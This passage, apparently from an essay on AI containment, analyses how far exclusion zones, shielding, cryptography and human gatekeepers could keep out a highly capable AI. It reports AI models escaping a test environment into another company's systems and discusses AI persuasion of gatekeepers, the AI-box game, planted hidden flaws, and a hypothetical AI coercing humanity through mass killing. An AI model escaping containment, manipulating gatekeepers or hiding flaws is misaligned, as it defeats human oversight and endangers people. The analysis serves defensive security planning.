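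Stuxnet crossed an air gap because people carried it in, so it is good evidence against the practices around air gaps but weak evidence against the physical limit. RAND's claim is therefore plausible for a barrier that nobody opens, but doubtful for one that staff open every day. The post raises a separate worry about new physics by comparing a superintelligence's inventions to the atomic bomb. Engineers can only design around the physics they know, and they cannot reliably estimate the chance that they have missed something.

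*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that provable defences generally depend on a "security assumption", such as the hardness of a mathematical problem or a part of the computer that the attacker can't tamper with. It is unclear, according to the paper, what the assumption could be for AI agents. An exclusion zone has a clearer assumption, which is that the room contains no sensor and nobody brings one in. This may still be difficult to check, as American officials in Moscow discovered.

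### How capability affects different boundaries

A more capable AI has a large advantage against some boundaries and almost none against others.

| Boundary | What greater capability could change | What it could not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing equipment | How much the AI infers from outside, and whether it gets someone to bring equipment in | An absent sensor records nothing |
| Shielding | How much the AI recovers from a faint signal | The wall's attenuation |
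| Software | How quickly the AI finds and uses flaws | Very little, unless someone has proved the code free of the relevant flaws |
| Cryptography | Whether the AI finds a mathematical shortcut | The proof behind the one-time pad |
| People | How convincing, patient and well informed the AI is | A message that never arrives persuades nobody |
| Equipment designed or built with AI | Whether the boundary itself contains a flaw that people cannot find | The results of tests that people can do without the AI |

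Shielding is an instructive case, because better analysis helps an eavesdropper only up to a known limit. Shannon showed that the most data a noisy channel can carry reliably, in bits per second, is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the channel's bandwidth in hertz, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise.

Suppose that, without a shield, a radio signal with a bandwidth of one megahertz would reach a receiver exactly as strong as the noise. The channel's capacity C, the maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably, would be a million bits per second. A 40 dB shield reduces C to about 144 bits per second. The transcript of an hour-long meeting, at 50 kilobytes, averages about 111 bits per second, so Shannon's limit does not rule out a transmitter inside sending out the words as people speak. A 100 dB shield reduces C to about half a bit per hour.

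Real receivers usually do worse than the formula allows. A more capable AI might come closer to the limit, but it couldn't exceed it. A 40 dB shield may therefore work partly because today's receivers are limited, while a 100 dB shield leaves a large margin. A leak around a pipe, or a receiver much nearer the wall, would change the figures for both.

Software is at the other extreme, because an AI can exploit a flaw that nobody else has found. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment that was meant to be isolated and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test environment* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). An owner who relies on software alone needs the defenders to find every serious flaw before an AI does.

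AI also helps defenders, who can use a model to find and fix flaws in their own code. This may eventually give the advantage to whoever can search first. But it doesn't help a factory that can't install a fix until next year, and if a system is air-gapped, someone still has to carry the fix to it.

### AI discoveries in cryptography

Several boundaries in the table depend on cryptography, which lets a site check the signature on a software update and a hospital confirm which program is running on a rented computer.

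Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

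Both companies are nevertheless moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. They had planned to finish several years from now. On December 2, the US National Security Agency had called for an immediate transition.

The assurance about the standards covers only these findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had already significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that was also designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Cryptographers study such reduced versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Neither discovery affected systems in use at the time, but the HAWK result shows that a post-quantum scheme can still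 be vulnerable to attacks found with AI.

The joint statement explains that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". How much trust they earn depends on how capable the attackers were. Suppose experts initially think there is a 20% chance that a cipher has a serious flaw, and that if it does, people have a 10% chance of finding it each year. After 30 years without a discovery, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 1%. If people have only a 1% chance of finding it each year, the chance that it exists falls only from 20% to about 16%.

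If an AI can find flaws that people would almost certainly miss, a cipher that has withstood only human attacks may not keep it out. A cipher that survives a determined search by the most capable AI has passed a much harder test, which is a good reason for laboratories to test their models on cryptography. The assurance is still limited, because the next model may be better at finding flaws.

Changing ciphers also comes too late for messages that someone has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If secrets must last x years, the switch to a safe cipher takes y years, and an attacker needs z years to break the old one, some secrets will come out too early whenever

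x + y > z.

If medical records must stay private for 30 years, the switch takes one year and an attack is ten years away, some records will need to stay private until 31 years from now, long after the attack becomes possible. The companies have shortened the time the switch takes. AI research could suddenly bring the attack closer, and a custodian cannot shorten the privacy period without breaking a promise to patients.

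### Persuading one gatekeeper

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", or routes that bypass the security protocol. Their third premise is that an AI cannot count on persuading a person and risks detection if it tries. According to the Forum post, this part of the RAND paper is stronger than the rest, although the post also mentions the best-known evidence against it.

That evidence comes from a game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. They communicated by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky could not offer real rewards, and the gatekeeper could refuse every request but had to keep talking. The gatekeeper won if the AI was still in the box when time ran out.

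Yudkowsky won the first two games, in 2002. After some people offered stakes of thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning one and losing two. He did not publish the transcripts, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers.

Three wins out of five disprove the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box, but they give little idea of how often people would. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of persuading one would run from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers curious about the game, and they knew that losing would not release an actual AI. But Yudkowsky had only human abilities and a few hours, while a real AI might have months.

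The games also concern confinement, where the gatekeeper has to talk to the AI because it is kept in the box for its answers. The guard of an exclusion zone can refuse to talk to any AI, but this helps only if the guard can recognize one. An AI could write to the guard posing as a supplier or a colleague, and the guard can't do the job without reading messages from colleagues.

Controlled studies provide better evidence about ordinary persuasion. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate an assigned topic online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant.

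A study led by Philipp Schoenegger, also from 2025, put participants in a position closer to the gatekeeper's because they had money at stake. They earned more for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader, either a paid person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. They chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time with the AI and 60% with a person. Many would have given the same answer anyway, so the AI changed fewer than 68% of their answers.

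Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political questions. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments and making the models larger had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI does not need to understand a gatekeeper deeply to persuade them if it can produce plausible claims faster than they can check them.

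None of these studies tested someone with a duty to keep a door shut. A participant risks nothing by changing an opinion about taxes, while a guard who breaks a clear rule may lose their job. The models tested were also much less capable than those of December 2026. Many people resisted persuasion, which partly supports RAND, but the studies offer no basis for assuming that each gatekeeper has only a 10% chance of giving in.

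### Requiring four gatekeepers to agree

The fourth premise turns uncertain persuasion into a safeguard by multiplying the AI's chances of failure. Suppose four gatekeepers must all agree before anything crosses, each has a 0.1 chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all four give in is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. In the example with Alice and Bob, RAND concludes that defenders can reliably reduce AIvan's chance of success until it is "vanishingly small". The Forum post is not sure that this is true, but would be excited if it were.

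The result depends heavily on the gatekeepers being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of some single cause that would sway all four at once. The chance that the AI succeeds becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099,

or about 1%. That is a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. More gatekeepers do not help much, as the following figures show.

| Gatekeepers who must all agree | Chance of success if they are independent | Chance with a 1% shared cause |
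| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

A second gatekeeper is clearly worth having. After the third, the owner would do better to look for shared causes of failure than to add more gatekeepers. Reducing the chance of a shared failure from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total chance that all four gatekeepers fail to about 0.11%, while adding four more would barely change it.

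A convincing forged order from the director could sway all four gatekeepers at once if they all report to that director. So could an AI assistant that they all use to check whether requests are genuine. A real emergency might also sway them, and an AI might be able to create one. The Forum post describes a hypothetical AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. All four gatekeepers would then face the same threat on the same day, however secure the room was, because they and their families live outside it.

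Some schemes use mathematics to require several people to cooperate. In 1979, Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into shares so that any chosen number of shareholders can recover it together, while fewer learn nothing about it. In a scheme that needs two people, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. Shamir's method makes this strictly true by using exact arithmetic on a limited set of numbers, so no amount of computing power can recover the secret from too few shares. The one-time pad is secure in the same sense.

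Owners often want more people to hold shares of the key than are needed to open the door, so that one illness doesn't lock them out. The extra holders also give the AI more people to try to persuade. If any four of eight holders can open the door, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least four give in is about 0.5%. That is fifty times higher than if there were only four holders and all four were needed.

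The 0.1 chance of persuading each gatekeeper is also for a single attempt. If an AI can approach each of four gatekeepers ten times, and the attempts are independent, its chance of persuading a given gatekeeper is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Its chance of persuading all four is then about 18%, compared with one in 10,000 if it gets only one attempt at each.

RAND's point about detection matters here. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, gatekeepers report half of the failed attempts, and a single report ends the operation. The AI can then keep trying until it succeeds or is reported. Its chance of passing each gatekeeper before being reported is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. Its chance of passing all four is roughly 0.1%, even with unlimited attempts. Getting gatekeepers to report odd requests may therefore protect a zone more than adding another gatekeeper would. It would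 also be wise not to punish gatekeepers for reporting something harmless.

All of these figures are calculated from the invented 0.1. At the low end of the confidence interval from Yudkowsky's games, four independent gatekeepers would all give in about one time in 2,000. At the high end, they would all give in about four times in five. Requiring several people makes persuasion harder in both cases, but whether success becomes "vanishingly" unlikely depends on how likely a single gatekeeper is to give in, which nobody has measured.

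### Time and scale

RAND also assumes that defenders have time to improve, according to the Forum post, which quotes the paper's call for repeated and thorough re-evaluation of security. Such re-evaluation could take years. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in months, a design might be out of date before builders finished the room. Companies were waiting 12 to 18 months just for the US government to accredit a finished SCIF.

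RAND's closest answer, in *Planning and Preparedness*, is that societies have to develop the necessary tools long before a crisis. Smith and colleagues, who include Vermeer, heard much the same from participants in RAND's exercises on rogue AI agents. This favours boundaries that rarely need re-evaluation, such as an empty room, over ones that depend on the latest software.

The Forum post also expresses doubt that anyone could protect a whole country this way. RAND hopes to defend critical and digital infrastructure in the US, and the post lists food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars among the things an AI could turn into weapons. Putting a chain of gatekeepers around all of them looks unrealistic. The objection is much weaker against a single exclusion zone, because its owner can choose what to put in it and can give up convenience that a power company cannot.

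According to the post, RAND's approach also has an advantage over methods that make one company's AI safe, because a barrier at the target works against anybody's AI, including a downloadable model whose safeguards someone has removed.

People who distrust the barriers can try to limit the AI instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. If it worked, the owner of an exclusion zone would never meet AIvan. The owner cannot bring about such an agreement, but can remove the microphones right away.

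### Checking a zone with instruments that depend on AI

A barrier based on physics works only if its builders followed the design. An owner may therefore send an inspector with a signal analyser, a scanner and a laptop to search the zone. But engineers now use AI to help design chips and write code, so an AI may have helped design or program both the zone's equipment and the instruments that test it.

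If the same AI model helped write the software in a door controller and the software that tests it, both may contain the same unintentional error, and the test could miss it. Buying the testing instrument from a different company would not help if that company used the same model. A deliberate flaw would be more serious, particularly if the AI that planted it is better at hiding flaws than the inspectors are at finding them.

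Computer scientists have worried about hidden flaws in software since before modern AI. In 1984, Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which turns human-readable code into a program a machine can run, could hide a flaw in the programs it produced, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code of those programs would not reveal the flaw. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create themselves.

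Even a very capable AI inspecting every program would face a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail, a program that decides whether a computer may run another program. A "sound" guardrail blocks every dangerous program, and a "complete" one blocks only dangerous programs. The paper proves that no automatic guardrail can be both, as long as "dangerous" depends on what programs do and applies to some programs but not others. Such a guardrail could decide whether any given program was dangerous, and mathematicians have shown that no automatic method can do this in every case.

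The paper also proves that no finite list of forbidden programs can include every dangerous one, since there are infinitely many. An owner who screens files entering a zone against known threats will always miss some.

These results are less discouraging for exclusion than for other uses of AI, because an exclusion zone can give up completeness, meaning that it can block harmless programs along with dangerous ones. A guardrail that blocks every program is sound, since no dangerous program gets through, and an empty room has the same effect. A zone that needs some software could accept a short list of closely studied programs and refuse everything else. Refusing so many harmless programs would make a public website unusable but may be tolerable in a vault. Someone would still have to establish that the listed programs were safe.

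Testing alone can't show that a zone will keep out an AI more capable than its designers. RESI, an institute whose founders include cryptographers, argues that tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent. It wants designers to specify safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees people can analyse before using them. This is still a research goal, so the owner of a zone cannot yet buy such a system.

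One way to use an AI's work without trusting the AI is to have it produce a mathematical proof. A small, simple program can check each step, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. The inspector still has to trust the checking program and the machine that runs it.

People still have to check that the AI proved the right thing. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, discusses this problem in relation to the July findings. The full attack on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers keys. The improvement against AES is subtler. A machine-checked proof could help, but only if the theorem is worded correctly, and often only a human expert can tell whether it is. For example, an inspector might receive a flawless proof that a door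 controller never sends data through its network port, when the controller also has a radio that the theorem doesn't cover.

The easiest claims to verify are those that people can test with simple equipment. An inspector can see that a cable is missing, and can use an old meter with no software to check that a switch breaks a circuit. To test a shielded wall, two people with a basic transmitter and receiver can compare readings with the door open and closed. This test works even if an AI designed the wall, because it measures the attenuation directly.

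A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for anyone to inspect by hand. An owner could watch how the manufacturer makes it, much as American officials learned to watch the construction of their embassies, but would still have to trust the design software. The alternative is to use older or much simpler parts for anything the boundary depends on. A mechanical relay is slow and bulky, but an engineer can take it apart and see what it does.

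Some inspections need AI because nothing else is sensitive enough, for example to pick out a faint suspicious signal among thousands of ordinary ones. The inspector then has to bring an AI into a room that is supposed to have none. The owner could remove people and papers from the room first, and keep or destroy the instrument afterwards, but someone still has to take the result out of the room.
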